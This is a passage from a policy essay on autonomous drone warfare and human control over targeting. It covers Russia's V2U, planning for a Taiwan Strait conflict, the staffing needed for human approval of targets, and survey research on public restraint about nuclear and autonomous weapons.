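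Russia's V2U drone is the strongest candidate for an autonomous weapon in regular use. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that Russia was using it in the Sumy region, that it could search for and select targets by itself, and that it carried a commercial processor from the American company Nvidia. The agency could identify the processor and camera from wreckage, but would have found it harder to establish that no Russian operator had picked the target in a particular attack.

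In mid-2026, Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS judged that nobody had fielded a drone with full autonomy on board, but that Russia had come closest with the V2U. Later in the same paper, however, they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Their first judgment is more careful, because there they spell out what full autonomy would require. If the Ukrainian account of the V2U is correct, by 2025 Russia had a weapon that met the less demanding US definition.

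### Mines needed a vote, drones did not

Finland had to win a vote in parliament, give the other members of the mine-ban treaty a full explanation and wait six months before it could lawfully make mines. During that wait, Russia could see what it was planning. Ukraine had no lawful way out of the treaty, and governments that were helping it fight objected when it tried to get out. No army had to take any of these steps before letting a drone choose a target, because no treaty on human control existed.

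A treaty would probably not have prevented the move away from human control. Threatened democracies gave up the mine ban even though it was clear, binding and popular, and even though mines matter less to either army than drones do. But a treaty with the same exit rule would have forced governments to announce before a war that they were giving up human control. In Ukraine, engineers and front-line units made most of the changes one software version at a time, and each change helped pilots hit targets they were already trying to hit.

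Progress was also slow enough for people to watch. Russia and Ukraine started the war with very few drones that could recognise a target and spent more than three years adding that ability as they fought. Armies that start their next war with such drones in stock will not have that delay.

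## What do plans for a war over Taiwan assume about human control?

American, Taiwanese and Chinese forces are preparing to use large numbers of drones in a possible war over Taiwan, which China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. American planners expect jamming to cut many drones off from their operators. In some studies, drones that lose contact would choose their own targets, while in others the drones depend on communication links that may not last.

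### A short crossing under heavy jamming

The Taiwan Strait is about 170 km wide, so an invasion fleet sailing at 15 knots could cross it in roughly six hours. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell 2026) cites an estimate that the Chinese navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip. The Allies landed about 156,000 on the first day of the 1944 Normandy invasion. China would therefore need many crossings, and the defenders' best chance is to sink or disable ships on the first few.

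The United States would have to do much of this from distant bases, with missiles. Wargames suggest that it could run out of long-range munitions within a week, according to *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a February 2025 study from Harvard's Belfer Center. One type of American anti-ship missile costs about $3 million and takes two years to build.

Drones are cheaper, but they would have to find their targets among escorts, decoys and fishing boats while China jammed radio and satellite navigation. Chinese experts study how to jam enemy drone swarms, so they presumably expect their own drones to be jammed too.

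### From Replicator to a new command

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones in less than two years. The Pentagon named some of the weapons, including the Switchblade 600 and the Altius-600, but did not disclose how autonomous they were. According to the Belfer Center study, the Switchblade is probably semi-autonomous, because operators program its targets in advance.

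Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in June 2024 that he wanted to use such weapons to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded, which would "buy time" for other forces to arrive. But small drones cannot reach the strait from distant American bases, and drones with enough range cost more, so the United States could afford fewer of them.

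The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. For 2027 the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it, about 240 times as much, according to CSIS. Much of the money may never arrive. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, is seeking $50 billion for autonomous systems through reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget measures with a simple majority in the Senate (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). That bill may not pass, according to Myers (2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). The Senate Appropriations Committee objects to paying for core defense needs with one-time money in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee notes that almost a year after Congress approved an earlier one-time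 sum, the Pentagon had committed only half of it.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, which will both buy drones and work out how to fight with them. He promised a four-star commander and new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Senators had proposed a similar command in June (Novelly 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The Pentagon plans to nominate the commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial capability by 1 October.

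According to an internal memo quoted by Vincent, the command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The mission statement does not mention human control, but such statements are short and the Pentagon's general policy still applies. The careers the command creates may matter more than its mission statement. If Legro is right that armed services escalate in the ways they prefer to fight, officers who have spent their careers on autonomous weapons will be quicker to recommend using them, though they should also know better than anyone how the weapons fail.

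### Taiwanese and Chinese plans

Taiwan's government has proposed buying more than 200,000 aerial drones and over 1,000 drone boats by 2033, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan*. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that Taiwan's industry can make only 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, against a target of 180,000 by 2028. They find that Taiwan's military still thinks of drones mainly as tools for surveillance and short-range attacks. Operators stay fairly close to their drones on such missions, which makes human control easier.

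China has a much larger drone industry, and its military is exploring autonomous swarms for both an invasion and a blockade. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025) examined Chinese military journals, technical papers and state media from 2020 to 2024. A 2020 report described a vehicle that could launch 48 fixed-wing drones to form a swarm, and in May 2021 state television showed a launcher for up to 200. A Chinese air force professor called the 2021 test an important step towards a "true swarm", which implies that China did not yet have one. These writings show what Chinese experts want to build, but they are not orders or official policy.

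China's public statements would barely restrict such swarms. Xi's call for AI to remain under human control is general, and the ban on autonomous weapons that China supports is too narrow to cover a swarm that an officer could recall.

### What the studies assume

CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) drew on recent wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and on a tabletop exercise in which participants devised ways to use drones around Taiwan. It concluded that China was better placed to use drones because it already had a large and varied fleet of them close to the island. It predicted that most American drones would be remotely piloted or semi-autonomous, but recommended autonomous ones for attacking ships.

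Pettyjohn and Campbell, who also work at CNAS, go further in their 2026 plan for Taiwan. They divide the approach to the island into four layers:

- **80 to 40 km from shore:** flying drones, drone boats and underwater drones search with their own sensors and attack any ship they find. Drone boats would do this inside designated "kill boxes".
- **40 to 5 km:** mines slow the landing craft, and salvos of 15 to 20 drones attack them from several directions.
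- **The last 5 km:** operators who can see the landing craft pick targets, and the drones can finish their attacks if they lose the link.
- **The beach:** small drones attack infantry while missiles and rockets hit vehicles. Some of the drones trail a control wire.

In this plan, human control is weakest far out at sea and strongest near the beach, where the targets are people. This is because operators near the beach can see their targets, whereas the planners don't expect reliable links 80 km away. They accept that drones will waste some attacks on unimportant ships in return for "unrestricted strikes on any ship approaching Taiwan".

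The plan is a concept with supporting calculations, and nobody has tested it in combat. The study estimates that a raid with 100 attack drones and 50 cruise missiles would damage about ten ships, and that the drones alone would hit only two or three. China has more than 140 major warships, so the defenders would need many such raids.

Large numbers of drones sharing data over a network were also decisive in simulations by the US Air Force and independent organisations, according to TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*. Asia Times reports that David Ochmanek, a RAND researcher who described the results, worried about electronic warfare, cyberattacks and limited bandwidth, and warned that the American victory in a 2020 simulation was Pyrrhic.

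A live American exercise in 2026 also relied on working communications links. Drones launched from a warship sank the retired frigate Simpson in the Atlantic while centres on shore coordinated the attack, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

| Study or exercise | Communications | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| TWZ, air force and other simulations | Drones share data over a network | Software helps choose and suggests how to attack |
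| CNAS, 2024 study | Most drones need an operator at some stage | Usually an operator; software for some attacks on ships |
| Belfer Center, invasion | Mostly lost | Software |
| Belfer Center, blockade | People stay in contact | People |
| Pettyjohn and Campbell, far from shore | Mostly lost | Software, within areas set in advance |
| Pettyjohn and Campbell, last 5 km | Short links that may fail near the target | An operator |
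| Small Wars Journal, live exercise | Working links to shore | Centres on shore coordinate, with AI help in targeting |

Underwater drones are harder to supervise than any of these, because radio barely penetrates seawater. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) describes a wargame on how long-range underwater drones could help the United States counter Chinese action against Taiwan. To approve an attack, an operator might have to bring such a drone close to the surface, where the enemy could find it.

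### How many people would 1,000 drones need?

CSIS reports three to six people per drone in Ukraine. At that rate, 1,000 drones in the air at once would need 3,000 to 6,000 people, roughly the crew of an American aircraft carrier. That is a lot of people to protect near the front, though a large military could find them. It could also need fewer, because one engineer can prepare several drones before launch and one commander can oversee several pilots.

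Suppose the drones fly themselves, and supervisors only have to approve or reject their targets. If each supervisor oversees *g* drones, a force of 1,000 drones needs 1,000/*g* supervisors. If each drone finds a different target and the attacks are spread evenly over *W* seconds, each supervisor has *W*/*g* seconds per decision. The table sets *W* to ten minutes, about how long landing craft would take to cover the last 5 km, and to one minute, for a concentrated attack.

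| Drones per supervisor | Supervisors needed | Time per target over ten minutes | Time per target over one minute | What the supervisor can judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 1 minute | The target and its surroundings |
| 10 | 100 | 1 minute | 6 seconds | The target, if the attack is slow |
| 50 | 20 | 12 seconds | 1.2 seconds | At best, whether the software's label looks right |
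| 100 | 10 | 6 seconds | 0.6 seconds | Mainly whether the group should attack at all |

Giving every target 30 seconds of attention would take 50 supervisors in the ten-minute case and 500 in the one-minute case. Even 500 is fewer than 3,000, so a shortage of people is a weak reason to drop human approval altogether. The number needed would be higher after accounting for relief crews, tired supervisors and attacks that bunch together.

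Approval is easier when drones attack the same target together, because a supervisor could approve one target for the whole salvo. If Pettyjohn and Campbell are right that 15 to 20 drones would attack together, 1,000 drones would make 50 to 67 salvos. The landing craft would come in waves of about 20, so a few supervisors could examine every craft in a wave if they had a clear picture.

All of this assumes that the communication links between drones and supervisors work. If jamming cuts those links, supervisors can't approve targets, however many of them are available. Jamming is therefore a much stronger reason to let drones choose their targets than a shortage of supervisors is.

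### Where human control is cheap and where it is costly

Human control does little to reduce a weapon's effectiveness when a person can make the important decisions before launch. Suppose an operator picks a large landing ship 80 km away and sends a drone at 180 km/h. The drone arrives after 27 minutes, by which time a ship moving at 15 knots has gone about 12 km. If the drone can recognise that ship again, it needs no further instructions. But tracking one ship through jamming and decoys is difficult, and the plan for Taiwan does not rely on it.

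A declared war zone can also make human control easier. A commander could warn civilian ships to leave, check that they had gone, and limit the drones to attacking a few classes of warship in a small area for an hour. The Belfer Center study predicts that most shipping companies will avoid the strait as tension rises, which would leave mainly ships involved in the fighting. This would make an invasion fleet a simpler target than fighters hiding in a city.

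But the fleet would probably include civilian ships. By 2019 China had access to at least 63 civilian vehicle ferries that could support military operations. Software that recognises ships by their shape cannot distinguish a ferry carrying troops, which is a lawful target, from an identical one carrying ordinary passengers, which is not. Chinese militia boats might also send false radio signals to attract drones. A rule to attack any ship would endanger hospital ships and vessels rescuing survivors, whom the law protects. A person looking at a good picture might notice lifeboats in the water, but receiving that picture requires the communications link that the planners expect to lose.

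In a blockade, most of the ships around Taiwan might be civilian. Chinese coast guard and militia vessels could begin by boarding merchant ships. The discussion in CSIS's *Report Launch*, about a wargame that the think tank ran 26 times, opens with this situation. According to the Belfer Center study, a president would be unlikely to authorise fully autonomous weapons here, because they would offer little advantage over crewed or remotely piloted ones and a mistake could start a larger war. Human control would be only a small military disadvantage in such a crisis, even with so many civilian ships present, because both sides would be trying to avoid shooting. If shooting began, having to check every ship would be a much greater disadvantage.

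Recognizing that a soldier on a beach is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is harder for software than identifying a type of ship. Operators could control some drones by wire, as in Ukraine, but only at short range. Pettyjohn and Campbell also propose robots with machine guns to cover the routes off the beach, but don't specify whether an operator would fire them. A robot that fired on its own could protect its operators from enemy fire, but it might also shoot people who had surrendered.

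### Is delegation unavoidable?

The Belfer Center study argues that the United States needs weapons that can fight without human guidance, because Chinese jamming would cut the links that other drones depend on. The number of weapons, the speed of combat and the fear that China will delegate first add to the pressure for autonomy. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS expect people to move back to remote-control stations and eventually "onto the loop rather than in it", where they would supervise attacks instead of ordering each one.

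The Belfer study estimated that fully autonomous weapons were at least five years away, but it defined them as weapons that can interpret the intentions of people and objects on the battlefield and adapt as the fight changes. A drone that attacks any large ship in a marked area needs far less capability, as the long-serving Harpy suggests. The five-year estimate is therefore a poor guide to when the outer part of a hellscape could exist.

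Horowitz also thinks autonomous weapons are increasingly important for a war in the Indo-Pacific, where communications may fail. But he thinks an accountable commander's order can supply enough human judgment. Limits on area, time and target type would then let people make the key decision before launch.

How well this works depends on how long the drones keep searching. If a commander checks a stretch of sea and the drones attack within half an hour, a ship at 15 knots can move only about 14 km in that time, so the commander still has a fair idea of what is there. After six hours, a ship from the far side of the strait could have sailed into the area. An underwater drone that waits for days may attack when the commander's information is no longer useful.

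Defenders who want to attack an invasion fleet far from shore through heavy jamming will probably have to let weapons select some targets. Restricting those weapons to short periods and small areas could still preserve a useful amount of human judgment, and near the beach operators could often choose the targets themselves. These arrangements would satisfy the American standard of "appropriate" judgment, but not a promise that a person would approve each attack.

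Commanders could also widen the limits step by step, as the brigade in the earlier example did. The first order might allow drones to attack three classes of landing ship for 30 minutes. If troops kept coming ashore from ferries, a commander might add ferries to the list. If drones arrived too late to find the fleet, the commander might let them search for several hours. Together, such changes could lead to an order to attack anything afloat.

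The Belfer Center study expects the president to decide whether to use such weapons at all, and notes that the defense secretary must approve the rules for using force. But a fleet could cross the strait in six hours, so commanders would want those approvals in advance, much as Admiral Stark's staff chose unrestricted submarine warfare before Pearl Harbor. The study assumes that intelligence would give Washington enough warning of an attack. If it did, the president could use the warning to limit the weapons by area, time and target, and to decide who could change those limits once the fighting started.

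## Would the public and officials defend the restraint?

A president who let drones choose their own targets in the Taiwan Strait would have to answer to voters, allies and American officers. Some campaigners count on these groups to object, and argue that public revulsion makes autonomous weapons unlawful under the Martens clause, a passage in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Researchers have tested how firm such objections are, mostly by asking people about hypothetical wars. Much of this work concerns nuclear weapons, which have a far stronger stigma than drones.

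### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a story that differ in one detail, and a computer randomly assigns each person one to read. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, politics and temperament, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail is the cause.

Suppose 1,000 people read about a drone attack, and half of them are also told that it would save soldiers' lives. If 52 per cent of those told approve, compared with 40 per cent of the rest, the estimated effect of the information is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. With only 200 people in each group, the margin grows to about 10 points, and the study could easily miss a real effect of 5 points.

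The method is good at showing what moves opinion but worse at predicting how many people would approve of something in a real war, because that share depends on the rest of the scenario.

### Nuclear strikes in imaginary wars

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they would prefer a nuclear or a conventional strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on a nuclear bomb. When nuclear and conventional missiles both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional missiles' chance fell to 45 per cent, just over half did. Most people seemed to avoid nuclear weapons only as long as conventional ones were about as likely to work.

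Sagan and Valentino then tested a much harsher case. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans a news story about a war with Iran, modelled on the choice President Truman faced in 1945. Iran starts the war by attacking an American aircraft carrier and killing 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. By the time the president must decide what to do, more than 10,000 American service members have died. The president can march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 more Americans, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender.

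The table shows how many people preferred each kind of bombing to the invasion. The figures come from a later article by the same authors, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, and from Preble's *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (2017).

| Alternative to the invasion | Iranian civilians killed | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | 67% |
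| Nuclear strike | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear strike | 2 million | Fewer than half |
| Nuclear strike, with a compromise peace also on offer | 100,000 | 40% |

Sagan and Valentino also asked whether people would approve if the president ordered the bombing anyway. At least 59 per cent would have approved of each of the three strikes in the first three rows. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), 60 per cent would have approved of the deadliest strike, even though it would have killed 100 Iranian civilians for every American soldier it spared. Some people who would not have chosen the strike themselves would still have backed a president who did.

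Many respondents also wanted to punish Iran. A large majority of those who favoured a nuclear strike thought ordinary Iranians shared the blame for the war because they had not overthrown their government. The compromise peace would have stripped Iran's supreme leader of political power but let him remain as a spiritual leader, with immunity from prosecution for war crimes. Only 41 per cent chose it, and almost as many preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 people, though the deal would have ended the war without an invasion.

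Americans are not unusual in their willingness to use nuclear weapons. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) reports an experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. In every country, a majority or near majority supported using nuclear weapons when they would work better than the conventional option, though support fell as expected civilian deaths rose. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons or attack civilians, the French and Americans were roughly level, and the British were consistently the least willing.

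Britons answer very differently when the question has no story attached. In a poll reported in YouGov's *The nuclear dilemma*, 6 per cent of Britons thought it acceptable for a country to use nuclear weapons first, and 84 per cent thought it unacceptable. Both results can be sincere, because people may hold a principle and still drop it when a story gives them a reason to.

### Is the Iran result too bleak?

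Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery think the Iran study gave people too little choice. They repeated it with changes in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). When asked to say in their own words what the United States should do, most people rejected both the invasion and the bombing. They wanted to negotiate, withdraw or attack military targets from the air, and many could not believe that anyone would propose bombing a city, according to UMass Amherst, where Carpenter teaches. More than 80 per cent agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack. People who had to think about law and ethics before reading about the strike were much less likely to approve of it.

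Taking the survey may also change people's views. *Breaking Bad?* (Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, 2020) reports that people who had just considered bombing the Iranian city were more likely to think, wrongly, that bombing civilians was legal. Telling respondents that earlier surveys found public support could also raise support.

In their reply, Sagan and Valentino stood by their view that Americans' commitment to sparing civilians is "shallow" when soldiers' lives are at stake, though they called the results deeply troubling and wanted research on how to change these attitudes. There are also good reasons to make survey respondents choose between fixed options. A president may run out of attractive options, as Britain's leaders believed they had in 1940, and an open question lets people avoid the dilemma. But presidents also shape which options the public hears about. Carpenter and Montgomery's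 findings probably describe opinion better at the start of a war, when negotiation still looks possible, and Sagan and Valentino's after the alternatives have failed.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) also object that the stories have no real political stakes, and they ran their own experiment on Donald Trump's actual remarks about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* points out that foreign-policy experts would probably denounce a nuclear strike in a real crisis, whereas the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the Iran story gave no advice on whether to launch one.

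Real wars also seldom have as clear an aggressor as the one in the story. The United States and Israel did go to war with Iran, on 28 February 2026, but they attacked first. In a poll reported in the Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War*, 30 per cent of Americans named the United States as most responsible and 28 per cent named Iran. If the desire for revenge accounts for much of the support in the experiment, a war with disputed origins should produce less support. A Chinese attack that sank an American carrier would be much closer to Sagan and Valentino's story.

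### Do people object to machines choosing targets?

In simple polls, most people oppose autonomous weapons. Carpenter found in 2013 that about 55 per cent of Americans opposed them, and the polling company Ipsos later found about 61 per cent opposed across many countries. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka cite both figures in their article *Algorithmic Aversion?*, but warn that some of these people may simply dislike war.

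In two survey experiments, Horowitz (*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, 2016) found that Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. He later told a student newspaper that once people learn adversaries already have the weapons, "all of a sudden those moral qualms go away" (The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*). In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected to the wording of Horowitz's questions. She has a point if the aim is to measure conscience, since a moral objection is still real when people can be talked out of it. But his questions are more useful for predicting behaviour in a war, because a government that wanted to use the weapons would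 make the same arguments.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations operation against insurgents in which a commander could send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Most initially preferred the remote-controlled drone, but opinion shifted quickly toward the autonomous one when people read that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling people that officers would take responsibility for any civilian deaths had no clear effect. However, the experiment used five versions of the story, with only about 200 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect.

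The same researchers and Anja Dahlmann have since run an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. The scenarios in earlier studies had often used terrorists as the enemy, which might have inflated support. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference to support in the new experiment. Information about the risk of mistakes affected support in much the same way in all four countries, and Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

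A broader survey from January 2026 gives campaigners some encouragement. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. But people who saw AI as generally useful were more willing to accept its military uses, and so, unexpectedly, were people who saw it as risky. The researchers suggest that some respondents regard military AI as dangerous but necessary. A government would defend it on the same grounds in a major war.

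These findings suggest that much of the opposition depends on beliefs about error rates, and in wartime the government would control most of the evidence about them. If officials announced that autonomous drones hit the wrong target less often than human pilots, few voters could check. A widely reported accident could also turn opinion against the weapons, particularly if it killed friendly troops.

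The experiments may understate how far opinion would move, because Rosendorf and his colleagues offered people a working remote-controlled drone as the alternative to an autonomous one. Under the jamming planners expect around Taiwan, the alternative might be a crewed aircraft or no attack at all. Horowitz's results suggest that many people would choose the autonomous drone over risking a pilot.

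### Are officials more restrained?

Officials seem more restrained than the public about using nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied records of wargames that American officials and officers played during the Cold War. The players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, partly because they feared escalation and worried about how the world would judge the United States. Some of the difference may come from the scenarios, since Soviet retaliation was often possible in the games but Iran in the public survey had no nuclear weapons. Players also had hours or days to argue with colleagues, while survey respondents answered alone in minutes.

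We can't assume that expertise guarantees restraint. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes experiments, begun in 2019, that used variations on the Iran story. In one version, only 100 Americans would die if the ground war continued. The results varied with people's politics and their desire to punish, among other things. The article warns against assuming that leaders would act predictably in a limited war or avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis.

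Officers' views on bombing civilians have changed for a practical reason. Valentino (2016), in *Moral Character or Character of War?*, argues that many American military leaders now think killing large numbers of civilians backfires, because it makes the enemy fight harder or drives people to join it. He also notes that few Americans died in recent wars, so there was less temptation to end them with a devastating blow. Neither reason would necessarily hold in a war in which thousands of Americans were dying each week. In the Second World War, officials did not restrain the bombing of cities.

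The evidence on autonomous weapons is thinner and mixed. In her 2013 survey, Carpenter found more opposition among military personnel, veterans and their families than among the general public, with the most among active-duty troops. This fits the argument that soldiers want weapons they can control, but they answered long before drones came to dominate the fighting in Ukraine. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers in 2019 and also found overwhelming opposition to fellow researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, though less opposition to work on other military projects.

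Senior officials and commanders, rather than any of these groups, would decide whether to give up human control, and the best evidence of their preferences is what they have done in office. Officials can want many autonomous weapons and still insist on controlling them, but the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 and the White House order to speed up deployment show that they do not share the public's unease about the technology. Reluctance in nuclear wargames is a poor guide to how they would treat drones, because a nuclear launch, unlike a change to a drone's settings, is rare, conspicuous and likely to bring retaliation.

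### What polls from real wars add

Sagan and Valentino argue that their experiment underestimates support for attacks on civilians because respondents were not experiencing the losses and dangers of war. Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* describes an Israeli experiment that supports their argument. People became more willing to back a nuclear strike after the researcher reminded them of their own deaths.

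American polls from the 1940s fit that view. Valentino finds virtually no public opposition to the bombing of German civilians. In August 1945, days after the atomic bombings, 85 per cent of Americans approved of them and 10 per cent disapproved. When another poll offered more choices a month later, 54 per cent would have used the two bombs on cities as Truman had, 14 per cent would first have dropped one on an unpopulated area, 5 per cent would not have used any, and 23 per cent wished the United States had quickly used "many more of them" before Japan could surrender.

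These answers came after the bombings, when the war had ended or was about to end, so they show approval of a decision that seemed to have worked. The public could not have demanded the bombings beforehand, because the bomb was secret.

Opinion softened in the decades after the war. When Valentino repeated the question almost seven decades later, 30 per cent supported dropping both bombs on cities and 2.5 per cent wanted more bombs dropped. Wording also affects the answers. In 2015, 46 per cent of Americans called the atomic bombings "the right thing to do", but about 29 per cent chose the bombing of both cities when a demonstration was among the options.

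British wartime polls suggest that fear doesn't always make people vengeful, and that people who knew what bombing was like were less eager to inflict it. In October 1940, during the Blitz, Britons were evenly divided on whether the air force should bomb German civilians in return. By the next spring a majority approved, but support was much higher in rural northern counties that had seen few bombs than in inner London, where opinion was still split.

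Smetana and Michal Onderco surveyed Russians about using nuclear weapons against NATO countries and found that opinion had stayed stable after the invasion of Ukraine, despite their government's threats (Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*). A long war evidently does not weaken every inhibition. However, most Russians had not come under heavy attack, so they had no reason yet to think nuclear weapons would save their own families, and some may have been careful about what they told a pollster.

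### What leaders could expect from the public

Most of these studies measure whether people approve of an act, which is much easier than demanding it. In a major war, the public would probably let a government give up human control over weapons if officials argued that this saved soldiers' lives, that the enemy had already done it, or that the software made fewer mistakes. All three arguments changed people's opinions in peacetime experiments where the participants had nothing at stake.

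Voters are less likely to actively press for dropping the restraint, because few of them follow how a drone selects its targets. That could change if newspapers reported that a ship had sunk while its drones waited for permission to fire. Members of Congress would then find it hard to defend the rule, and a president who wanted to keep it would need a good explanation.

Public opinion can hold a government back only if people know what it has done. They would learn of a nuclear strike within hours, but they might never hear of a waiver or a looser reading of "appropriate" judgment. Critics would also need a rule to appeal to. Carpenter and Montgomery found that people became more restrained when they thought about law and ethics, and opponents of city bombing can remind them of the Geneva Conventions. The Pentagon directive that opponents of autonomous weapons can cite does not require a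 person to approve each attack. A treaty or statute that did would give officers, judges and journalists a clear promise to hold the government to. But the mine ban was also a clear promise, and five threatened democracies still left it.
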